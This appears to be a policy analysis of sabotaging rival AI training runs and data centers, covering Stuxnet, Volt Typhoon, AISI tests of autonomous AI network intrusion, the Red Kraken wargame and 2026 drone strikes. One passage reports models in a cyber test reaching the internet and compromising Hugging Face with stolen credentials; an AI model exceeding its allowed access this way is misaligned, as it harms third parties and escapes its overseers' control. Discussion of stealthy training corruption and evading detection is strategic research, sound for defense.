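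If hackers shut down a site once a week and each shutdown stopped training for a full day, a 100-day run would take about 117 days. To match the 25% slowdown that DeepCent suffers in *AI 2027*, the shutdowns would have to stop training for one and three-quarter days a week for months. Meanwhile, the company's engineers would be trying to prevent them, and the company could also move the run elsewhere.

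Destroying equipment could cause a longer delay. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace, and a company that lost many of its chips would have to wait for new ones from a supply chain with little spare capacity. But AI chips slow down or switch off when they overheat, so cutting the cooling wouldn't necessarily ruin them. Hackers could also aim for gradual damage that looks like ordinary wear, which would be harder to trace but would give the company time to order replacements.

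An attacker could quietly corrupt a rival's training run, making the finished model worse or planting a flaw in it, without breaking into the company. One example in Barnett and Scher is poisoning data on the public internet, which AI developers collect for training. But developers in the attacker's own country might collect the same data.

*(A)iSpy* (2026), a study of attacks on training systems, found that a slight loss of quality can fall within the normal variation between runs, so developers would struggle to attribute it to an attack without a clean run for comparison. But damage that small may not help the attacker much. If a company's models gain 24 points on a test over a year, a hidden loss of two points sets the company back about a month. A much larger loss would lead the developers to investigate.

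The delay also depends on when the developers find the problem. Suppose corruption begins on day 20 of a 100-day run and they discover it on day 80. If they know when it began, they can go back to the day-20 checkpoint and lose 60 days of training. If they can't tell which checkpoints are clean, they lose all 80 days.

Much of DeepCent's delay in *AI 2027* comes from fear of corruption, which might cause a longer delay than corruption itself. A false claim to have planted a flaw would work best against a company with poor records. Developers could dismiss the claim sooner if they had logged every change to their data and code and could repeat part of the run to check the result.

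### Stuxnet at Natanz

Hendrycks and colleagues liken quietly corrupting a rival's training to Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Barnett and Scher list other precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, but Stuxnet is the best documented.

The Natanz plant uses thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to separate out the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. Its control computers had no internet connection. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, concluded that the Stuxnet malware must have reached them on a removable drive. Staff may have carried it in without knowing their own computers were infected. In Phreak FM's (2026) more detailed account, Israeli operatives tested the malware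 on real centrifuges at Dimona, an Israeli nuclear site, and then passed infected drives to contractors.

The attackers behind Stuxnet seem to have wanted the centrifuges to break gradually. An early version, active by late 2007, secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) in one part of the plant. That could have damaged many machines without making the operators suspicious, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). A later version ran the centrifuges too fast for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, and then slowed them down for 50 minutes. During each attack, it turned off the warnings that would have alerted the staff.

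By November 2009 Iran had installed 8,692 centrifuges at Natanz. Albright and colleagues estimated from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 of them, or 11.5%, over the next few months. Iran could lose 10% of these unreliable machines in a normal year, so Stuxnet caused roughly a year's worth of extra breakage, and the plant's usual failures helped to hide it. In 2010 the researchers could not rule out bad parts as the cause, and they had no confirmation that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet was designed to attack.

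Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges." Another senior official said Iranian vigilance had prevented any harm. But according to an assessment by Albright's institute, quoted in Iran Times, the plant shut down many cascades for months, which probably limited further damage. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) reported that hundreds of new machines then arrived to replace the broken ones, despite international sanctions.

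Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to two years, partly because they measure different things. The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were failing, and stayed higher afterwards. The institute concluded that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but didn't delay the buildup of enriched uranium, and that destroying centrifuges by cyberattack might be harder than people thought. Phreak FM puts the setback at one to two years. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, stresses the damage to the program's credibility and momentum.

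The institute's evidence is stronger because inspectors measured the uranium. Still, the centrifuges were producing far less than their design allowed, so Iran might have had more uranium without the attack. Iran may also have had materials for only a limited number of replacement centrifuges. A delay of some months in the plant's expansion is plausible, but a two-year delay is hard to reconcile with a stockpile that kept growing.

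Estimates of how long Stuxnet was active before its discovery in 2010 range from 18 months to three years. That December, *The Stuxnet Computer Worm* (Kerr, Rollins and Theohary, 2010), a report for Congress, still described the actual target as unknown. Later reporting held the United States and Israel responsible, but neither has officially admitted it. The attackers chose malware over a physical attack to avoid both blame and escalation, according to press reports reposted by the blog Law in Action.

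Iran didn't respond to Stuxnet with military force. Cyberattacks on dozens of American banks began in 2011, and American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with them. Many analysts saw the attacks as partly a response to Stuxnet.

The sabotage became more violent over time. The United States Institute of Peace describes two waves of attacks widely linked to Israel. The first, from 2010 to 2012, consisted mainly of cyberattacks and assassinations. The second began in 2018 and included explosions and a raid by Israel's intelligence service. In 2021 a blackout hit Natanz. Albright told The Intercept (2021) that power is easy to restore, but that a sudden cut that also disabled the backup supply would have destroyed some centrifuges. Fifteen years of sabotage had delayed Iran's nuclear program but hadn't removed the pressure for a military strike, and in June 2025 Israel and the United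 States bombed Natanz.

### From centrifuges to training runs

Stuxnet shows that a government can reach machines with no internet connection. An isolated training site still needs data, software updates, spare parts and staff, and each could give an attacker a way in.

Other features make an AI project a harder target. Iran used the same type of centrifuge for years, so the attackers could study it and build a weapon for it. AI companies change their chips and software often, and a training run may be over in 100 days. Barnett and Scher worry that governments are too slow to develop the right methods in time. Recovery is also easier, because a company can copy a checkpoint to another site, while a new centrifuge has to be manufactured. In a blackout like the one in 2021, an AI company would mostly lose some unsaved work, since chips have no spinning rotors to crash.

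A single successful cyberattack would therefore probably delay training by days if it cut the power, and by weeks to a few months if it destroyed scarce equipment or corrupted a run for a long time. A six-month delay would usually require several successful attacks in a row on a company already alert to the threat.

Even a short delay could matter if AI is advancing quickly. Iran's nuclear program has lasted decades, so a delay of a few months made little difference to it. In *AI 2027*, losing three of the last nine months before superintelligence could let a close rival catch up with the leader, though spoiling one training run would stop only part of the leader's work.

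### Chinese access to American infrastructure

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, gained lasting access to American communications, energy, transportation and water systems. In 2024, American agencies said the group had been inside some networks for at least five years. American officials think it was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis, and CSIS's *Red Kraken* cites this as a model for what Beijing might do over Taiwan. China denies any involvement.

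Large data centers depend on the power grid and often on public water supplies, so this access could be useful against AI companies. But a hacker inside an electric utility may not be able to cut power to a particular data center, and many of the largest sites have their own generators. Volt Typhoon's known targets are also weak evidence about whether Chinese hackers have reached the computers that train AI models.

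There is no public sign that China has used the access to cause damage. Doing so would show the Americans where to look, and they could then shut the hackers out. Beijing probably wouldn't risk losing access that would be so useful in a war over Taiwan just to delay a training run by a few days. It might take that risk if it thought the run would decide the AI race, or if a war had already started.

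The case also suggests that such operations don't stay secret. American agencies identified the hackers and blamed China before any damage was done. If a power failure stopped a major training run, the US government would immediately suspect China and might respond before investigators had ruled out an accident.

### The AI Security Institute's network tests

Stuxnet took skilled teams years of work, but AI could make the break-in much less work. On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reported that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, without human help.

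The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, unlike an easier network from earlier in the year. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behavior in its earlier simulations. The results below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

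| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer." With $1 million, a government could pay for almost 6,000 attempts at $168 each, enough to target every supplier and contractor of an AI company many times.

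The conditions favored the models. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally limit their use for hacking, and a setup error gave them a head start. No security team was watching the network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. All 12 runs succeeded, which would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%, but they all used the same network, so they don't show how the model would do against a different one.

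The lack of defenders matters most for sabotage. Hackers may need only a few hours of access to steal a file, but could have to stay hidden for weeks to corrupt a training run. The security company Irregular tested this ability separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though only GPT-6 Astra could solve Zero Energy. Irregular judged GPT-6 Astra a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model's successes didn't extend to fully hardened targets.

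AISI said its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular tested only the earlier model, so its finding doesn't contradict the rating for GPT-6.2 Astra.

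AI models have also broken into real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking a cyber test had gotten onto the internet and used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to compromise Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models. Such a site is a worrying target because many AI developers download models and data from it.

AI may also be getting better at attacking the kind of industrial equipment that controls power and cooling. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in three of 10 attempts.

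### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported in September that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks AI currently helps attackers more. An attacking AI gets immediate feedback on whether a break-in has worked and can try again if it hasn't, while a defending AI often gets no clear sign of success. The defending AI also has to work on systems that people are using, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Companies therefore want a person to approve each change, which slows them down.

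AI also helps defenders fix flaws before anyone can use them. The developers of Linux, which runs most servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month in the fall of 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At the start of November, experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in the use of such flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). After AISI's December results, the NCSC called the improvement in AI hacking a "major step change" (NCSC, 2026, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*).

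The leading AI companies are better placed than most defenders. They can use their newest models to look for flaws in their own systems before anyone else has those models, and they can afford large security teams. But they constantly change their code and give AI agents wide access to it, which keeps creating new weaknesses. Chismon's argument about live systems applies to them less during training, because they can pause and restart a run without cutting off customers.

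If better AI makes better hackers, the country that leads in AI also gains an advantage in cyber sabotage. In *AI 2027*, for example, American attacks slow DeepCent more than Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain. This advantage would be a problem for MAIM, which depends on the trailing country being able to stop the leader. The trailing country could reduce its disadvantage by stealing the leader's model, recruiting insiders or, as Volt Typhoon did, gaining access to networks years in advance.

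### The Red Kraken exercise

On July 21, 2026, CSIS ran an exercise to see how China might use cyberattacks in a crisis over Taiwan. A bipartisan group from the House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party played the US government. Red Kraken, an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played the Chinese government.

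The game began in the summer of 2027. A huge Chinese military exercise had effectively quarantined Taiwan, and American intelligence had found preparations for cyberattacks on the transportation networks the US military would need. China wanted to delay the American deployment and put domestic political pressure on the US administration.

Each side divided a limited number of tokens among 10 possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail. The other five involved newer weaknesses, many in AI systems, that could be exploited with methods such as false sensor data and hidden instructions that trick an AI agent. A side won a target by putting at least three more tokens on it than its opponent did.

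The game had three moves:

1. The Americans spread their defenses widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days, while trains and planes kept running.
2. The Americans protected the main transportation hubs but left commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with the software and IT companies that connect shippers, carriers and the government.
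3. The Americans again defended many targets. Red Kraken went after undefended AI software for planning shipments, and tried to corrupt the data that people use to schedule cargo.

CSIS concluded that China could slow an American mobilization by combining access it already had with selective disruption and false data, while keeping its intentions unclear. The damage only had to last while Washington was trying to move troops and decide whether China was sending a signal or starting a war. CSIS recommends more exercises with AI opponents and wants government contracts to require protected backups and tested ways to restore earlier versions of AI models.

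The rules probably helped Red Kraken find weak spots. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on each of the 10 targets. The attacker needs six tokens to win a target, so it can win five by ignoring the other five. Any attacker able to concentrate its forces would do well against a defense spread this thin, with or without AI. CSIS also ran the exercise with only one group of players. An agent trained on past Chinese operations may not predict what Beijing would do in an unprecedented crisis.

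The exercise didn't include attacks on AI training. A delay of three to five days would usually matter much less to a training run than to an army trying to reach Taiwan, but confusion about China's intent could be just as dangerous. If a power failure stopped a large training run during the same crisis, American leaders might have to respond before they knew whether China was trying to slow their AI, delay their troops or begin a war.

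## Attacks on data centers in the wars of 2026

Unlike a power failure, a drone strike can't pass for an accident. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Persian Gulf, and that fall Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers. These attacks are the best evidence so far of what kinetic strikes do to data centers, though none of the sites housed a leading AI project.

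### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On February 28, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at the Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). On March 1 the drones damaged three data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organizations. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that Amazon described two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as "directly struck" and said a drone had landed near a third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and firefighting caused water damage in some places.

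AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which it keeps far enough apart that one fire or flood shouldn't disable two. Iranian drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, and customers lost basic computing, storage and database services. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the outages spread to banking and payments.

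Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that Iran then declared 18 technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, legitimate military targets.

On September 15, Amazon announced that it was "unable to restore" anything its customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones. By then its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reports that customers permanently lost data in Bahrain too. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon said it was replacing the equipment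 but gave no date for reopening.

In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connecting them would be targets if the fighting resumed. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus that OpenAI and its partners planned in Abu Dhabi, originally on a ten-square-mile site. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* says the project is reportedly under review. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* says the UAE is also considering underground data centers.

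If the UAE shrinks or buries Stargate, the threat will have affected frontier AI more than the March strikes did. But investors are still putting money into data centers in Saudi Arabia and Oman that will draw several gigawatts.

### Russia, Ukraine and the Yandex strikes

Russia began the fall exchange in mid-September, when it stepped up attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thinks battlefield setbacks led Moscow to look for other ways to defeat Ukraine, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure*. The attacks damaged at least six data centers, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). Some of the damaged data centers were in ordinary Kyiv office buildings.

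Ukraine responded with attacks on Yandex, which provides Russians with services including email, taxis, food delivery and payments. Its cloud business had about 64,000 customers.

| Date | Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 23 | Russia | Internet infrastructure around Kyiv | About 100,000 households lose fixed-line internet |
| Sept. 25 | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damage, but services continue from backup sites |
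| Sept. 26 | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shutdown, which interrupts several TV channels |
| Oct. 8 | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire and complete shutdown |
| Oct. 9 | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules out of action |
| Oct. 10 | Russia | Tenet, Odesa, and a bank facility in Kyiv | Hits on both sites |
| Oct. 11 | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| Oct. 14 | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo (under construction) | Apparent damage to the building |

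The two Kyiv data centers show how much backups matter. Cosmonova's customers went off the air, while Datagroup had other sites to switch to, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

Yandex also had backups, but Ukraine kept hitting more of its sites. After the first strike, Yandex moved work from Sasovo to its other data centers, but its network's connectivity still fell to about 70% of normal, according to Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026). Within four days, Ukraine had hit three of the company's six data centers. Yandex then advised customers not to rely only on switching between parts of its own cloud, and arranged for competitors, including VK Cloud, to host some of them. By October 23, drones had also hit a server farm belonging to VKontakte, a social network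 with the same owner as VK Cloud, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

The disruption extended beyond Yandex's own apps. Some users couldn't access their money, and people with diabetes had trouble with services that monitor their blood sugar. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis or food, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). On October 10 Yandex rewrote its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes.

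Yandex trains its AI models on three supercomputers. Two are reportedly in Sasovo. The third, Galushkin, is in Vladimir and is one of the most powerful in Russia. Yandex hasn't disclosed whether the strikes damaged any of them. All three use Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020 that Russia can't easily replace, so the Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that the strikes will set Russian AI back further. That is likely if fire or water reached the chips, but less likely if the buildings only lost power and cooling. The article predicts almost no effect on the global AI race, since Russia may be three to five years behind the United States and China.

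Ukrainian drones hit a data center in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) calls it the country's top data center. The attack also killed one person and damaged homes, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). A strike on an unfinished data center can delay the computing power its owner was counting on, though it doesn't interrupt services already running.

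Russia's digital minister called the Yandex attack unprecedented and said he was working with the Defense Ministry to protect the company's facilities. Vladimir Putin held a meeting on cybersecurity on October 14 but didn't mention the strikes in the public part.

The next day Putin said of attacks on Russian sites, "They made the first move. We started responding." The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) interprets this as a promise to retaliate for the attacks on data centers. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) notes that he might have meant Russia's own attacks on Ukrainian data centers. President Zelensky had already called the Yandex strikes a reply in kind. Each leader presented his side's attacks as retaliation, and fear of retaliation evidently hadn't stopped either from continuing.

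### Why the damage lasts

Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that data centers are so vulnerable because they are big, they can't move, and their systems depend on one another. A conventional data center averages about 100,000 square feet, and those for frontier AI can be much larger. A cloud company can move its data but not its buildings, whereas an air force can move its bombers when an enemy threatens their base, as the United States did in October.

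Because a data center's systems depend on one another, an attacker can stop the site by hitting its power, cooling or network connections, without destroying its chips.

Cheap weapons are enough to damage a data center. Long-range attack drones like the ones Iran and Russia use typically cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Suppose a drone costs $50,000 and the defenders shoot down 90% of them. If the attacker sends 30, for $1.5 million, three get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 96% (1 − 0.9^30). Defenders who stopped 99% would lower that chance to about 26%, but sending 300 drones, for $15 million, would raise it to about 95%. One drone won't usually destroy a whole data center, and at Kaluga only part of the site stopped working. But a single facility for training AI can cost $25 billion, so an attacker can afford many attempts.

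Repairs to attacked data centers are slow. Six months after the March strikes, Amazon still couldn't say when its Gulf regions would return to normal, although money wasn't the obstacle. The company plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure and equipment in 2026. At that rate, it would spend the price of a $25 billion site in about six weeks, but building one takes years. Yandex's repairs will reportedly take months (RFE/RL, *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*), and experts cited by Euronews say restoring all the Russian sites could take months or years.

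Customers recovered much faster if they had copies somewhere the attacker hadn't reached. Copies in a neighboring zone were less reliable, because availability zones protect against accidents, which rarely strike two places at once, while an enemy can deliberately disable two zones in a morning. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of accidental failure in any year, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail in the same year only about once in 3,400 years.

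After a strike, an AI company could easily restore its model weights and checkpoints from copies kept on several continents, but it could not easily replace the lost computing power. If it had five equal sites and lost one, it would still have 80% of its compute and could give the most important training run priority. A kinetic strike can therefore close a site for six months or more, much longer than most cyberattacks could, while delaying the company's best model by much less. To delay that model by six months, an attacker would probably have to hit several sites, as Ukraine did with Yandex.

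### How far the cases apply to an AI race

When the data centers were attacked, Russia had been fighting Ukraine on a large scale since February 2022, and Iran was already exchanging fire with the United States and Israel. Commanders in both wars targeted data centers along with refineries, warehouses and military bases, so they didn't have to decide whether a data center was worth starting a war over. A president who considered bombing a rival's training run in peacetime would have to make that decision.

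The targets were also small by the standards of frontier AI. The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, much of which served ordinary customers. Amazon's New Carlisle site can supply about nine times as much power to its computing hardware. Neither Amazon's Gulf customers nor Yandex's were about to build superintelligence, so the owners and their governments, though they had reason to be angry, had no reason to think they had lost a contest for world power.

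No nuclear power has struck another's frontier data center. Ukraine hit data centers in nuclear-armed Russia, which responded with further conventional strikes. That is mildly reassuring, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and had been attacking Russian territory for years. Iran hit an American company's buildings in two countries outside the United States. Neither case is much of a guide to how the United States would react to a missile strike on a data center in Indiana, or how China would react to an American strike on a Chinese one.

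Distance would also make such attacks harder between China and the United States, which have an ocean between them. Iran is just across the Gulf from the UAE, and Ukraine can launch long-range drones at Russia from its own territory. *Data Center Warfare*, by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, argues that a location inside either country protects a data center from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks." Agents could get around this by smuggling in small drones and launching them nearby, as Ukraine did against Russian airfields, though they would probably find it easier to damage a transformer than to destroy a campus.

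### When a data center is a lawful target

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, forbids attacks on civilian property. A data center loses that protection if it becomes a military objective. To qualify, it must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or damaging it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

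A data center that serves an army as well as the public can pass both tests, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Armed forces now use commercial clouds to store intelligence, run AI and choose targets. UNIDIR adds that lawyers must assess the military advantage without considering backups, so an army's ability to switch to another site doesn't by itself make it unlawful to attack the first one.

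An attack that passes both tests is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attacker targeting a cloud data center would have to consider effects such as failed payments and medical services, some of them in other countries. Attackers and defenders must both take feasible precautions. UNIDIR asks whether this could oblige governments or companies to keep military and civilian data in separate buildings, which would make the civilian ones harder to justify as targets. It also leaves open whether data can itself be a military objective and whether engineers who keep a shared data center running could lose their protection as civilians.

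The 2026 attacks are difficult to judge by these rules. Iran said Amazon supported the US military, but UNIDIR found no public information on whether the three Gulf sites were contributing to military operations. Russia's Defense Ministry said two of its targets, belonging to Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, provided internet service to Ukraine's armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). If that is true, the sites may pass the first test, but Russia would still have to weigh the harm to civilians. Zelensky's reason, that Russia had done the same, isn't enough, because the 1977 treaty that contains the two tests bans reprisals against civilian property and both countries have joined it. A strike on Yandex would need its own military justification, as would the strike on Sberbank's site, where any contribution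 to the war still lay in the future.

A frontier training run raises the same difficulty. An attacker might fear what the finished model could do in a war several years away, but it is hard to call such a distant possibility a definite advantage now. If no war has begun, the attacker first needs a legal basis for using force at all. The UN Charter normally allows force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with Security Council authorization, and training a model is not an armed attack.

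The law may do little to protect data centers in practice. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* says that governments like Iran's and Russia's are unlikely to care about the line between combatants and the technology industry.

### Proposals for defense

Vogt and Kollars argued in June 2026 that military planners should treat data centers as "key terrain," meaning ground that gives an advantage to whoever controls it. They want planners to prepare to protect the largest campuses from sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes. American developers are increasingly concentrating computing in such campuses, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a proposed 40,000-acre campus in Utah with its own gas pipeline.

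Vogt and Kollars also want planners to revise their scenarios for Asia. Most scenarios for an invasion of Taiwan focus on major ports and the area around Taipei, but companies are putting new AI data centers in the south of the island, which might give China another reason to land there. In Johor, Malaysia, where American and Chinese companies both have data centers, Vogt and Kollars think China would be more likely to use diplomatic pressure than missiles.

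Martin thinks governments and companies can reduce the risk, but that no cloud company in the Gulf can reasonably promise customers that attacks won't disrupt its services again. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) recommend spreading data centers out, treating them as critical infrastructure and protecting them against threats besides hacking. In the United States, treating them as critical infrastructure would partly require a formal designation. The industry has none under the national security memorandum that triggers federal coordination, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). A designation could settle in advance which agency is responsible for stopping drone attacks, though it wouldn't itself stop them.

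Mehdi Paryavi, who founded a data center think tank and advises the UN, wants Europe to concentrate its AI data centers in a few heavily guarded zones rather than spread them out. These zones might be underground or behind missile defenses like Israel's Iron Dome (Kitson, 2026, *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets*). He concedes that this might slow the growth of AI.

Dispersal works well for stored data and everyday services, which a company can run from almost anywhere, as long as some of the sites are out of the enemy's reach. The three Yandex data centers that Ukraine hit were in three different regions of Russia. Large training runs are harder to disperse because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Guarding a few sites may make more sense for training, though the owner loses much more at once if the defenses fail.

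Building good air defenses also takes experience. After the March strikes, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar signed defense cooperation agreements with Ukraine, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's attacks on digital infrastructure*.

Building data centers underground would protect them from most drones, but it would be slow, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that rivals would see a bunker as a bid for AI dominance. The UAE has an obvious reason to want one because Iran has already bombed the country, but a bunker that protected an American AI project from Iranian drones would also make the project harder for China to attack.

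## The proposal to prepare strikes on Chinese data centers

On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which raises the possibility of bombing data centers in China. Iranian drones had hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf six months earlier. The author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program and worked on national security in the Obama administration. In *AI 2027* the Pentagon plans strikes to protect an American lead, whereas Stokes considers what the United States might do if China were about to reach AGI first.

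### Five routes from AGI to power

Stokes doesn't predict when AGI will arrive. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists, and describes five ways it could change the balance between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
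- political effects that follow from AGI's arrival

Stokes sees limits on each route. A country with AGI wouldn't automatically dominate the other. It would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases turning the technology into power "could prove unworkable." His view is closer to Fearon and Mitre's than to Aschenbrenner's.

Most of these routes would probably be slow, since people would still have to build the factories and armies would have to adopt the weapons. Loss of control could happen faster, but an American AGI could cause that too, so it isn't a reason to fear only China's.

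These limits weaken the case for a strike. If a Chinese AGI needed five years to change the military balance, the United States could use that time to copy it, catch up or build defenses.

Stokes also doubts that China is racing for AGI the way American companies are. He writes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

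He divides the future into four phases. The table adds what bombing China's data centers could achieve in each phase. These additions are inferences from how AI systems work and are not part of his analysis.

| Phase | What a strike could achieve |
|---|---|
| Both countries are pursuing AGI | Slow Chinese AI in general, before anyone knows who will be first |
| One is on the cusp of AGI | Interrupt the last stretch of work, if American spies recognize it in time |
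| One has AGI and the other doesn't | Limit how many copies China can run, though it may have stored the model weights elsewhere |
| Both have AGI | Reduce China's computing power, probably as part of a wider war |

The purpose of a strike is clearest in the second phase. But Stokes warns that the boundaries between the phases might be unclear if AGI's arrival is "neither discrete nor observable." In that case, American leaders might not know that the second phase had begun until it was over.

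### What Stokes recommended and what the headlines said

Stokes makes nine recommendations to American policymakers, none of which is to bomb data centers or other targets. The dispute stems from his recommendation to hold a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Other recommendations are to track the inputs to AGI, keep American technology from helping Chinese AI, and open diplomatic channels on AI with both China and US allies.

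Stokes wants the government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or kinetic strikes could stop China. The strikes might come before China had finished its AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." Stokes thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, from the French site Developpez.com.

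At an online event on September 3, Stokes went further, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such extreme measures. He compared this to how earlier policymakers learned the science of nuclear weapons and then worked out what it meant for policy. Deciding what intelligence to collect is an early part of military planning, though a government can do it and never attack.

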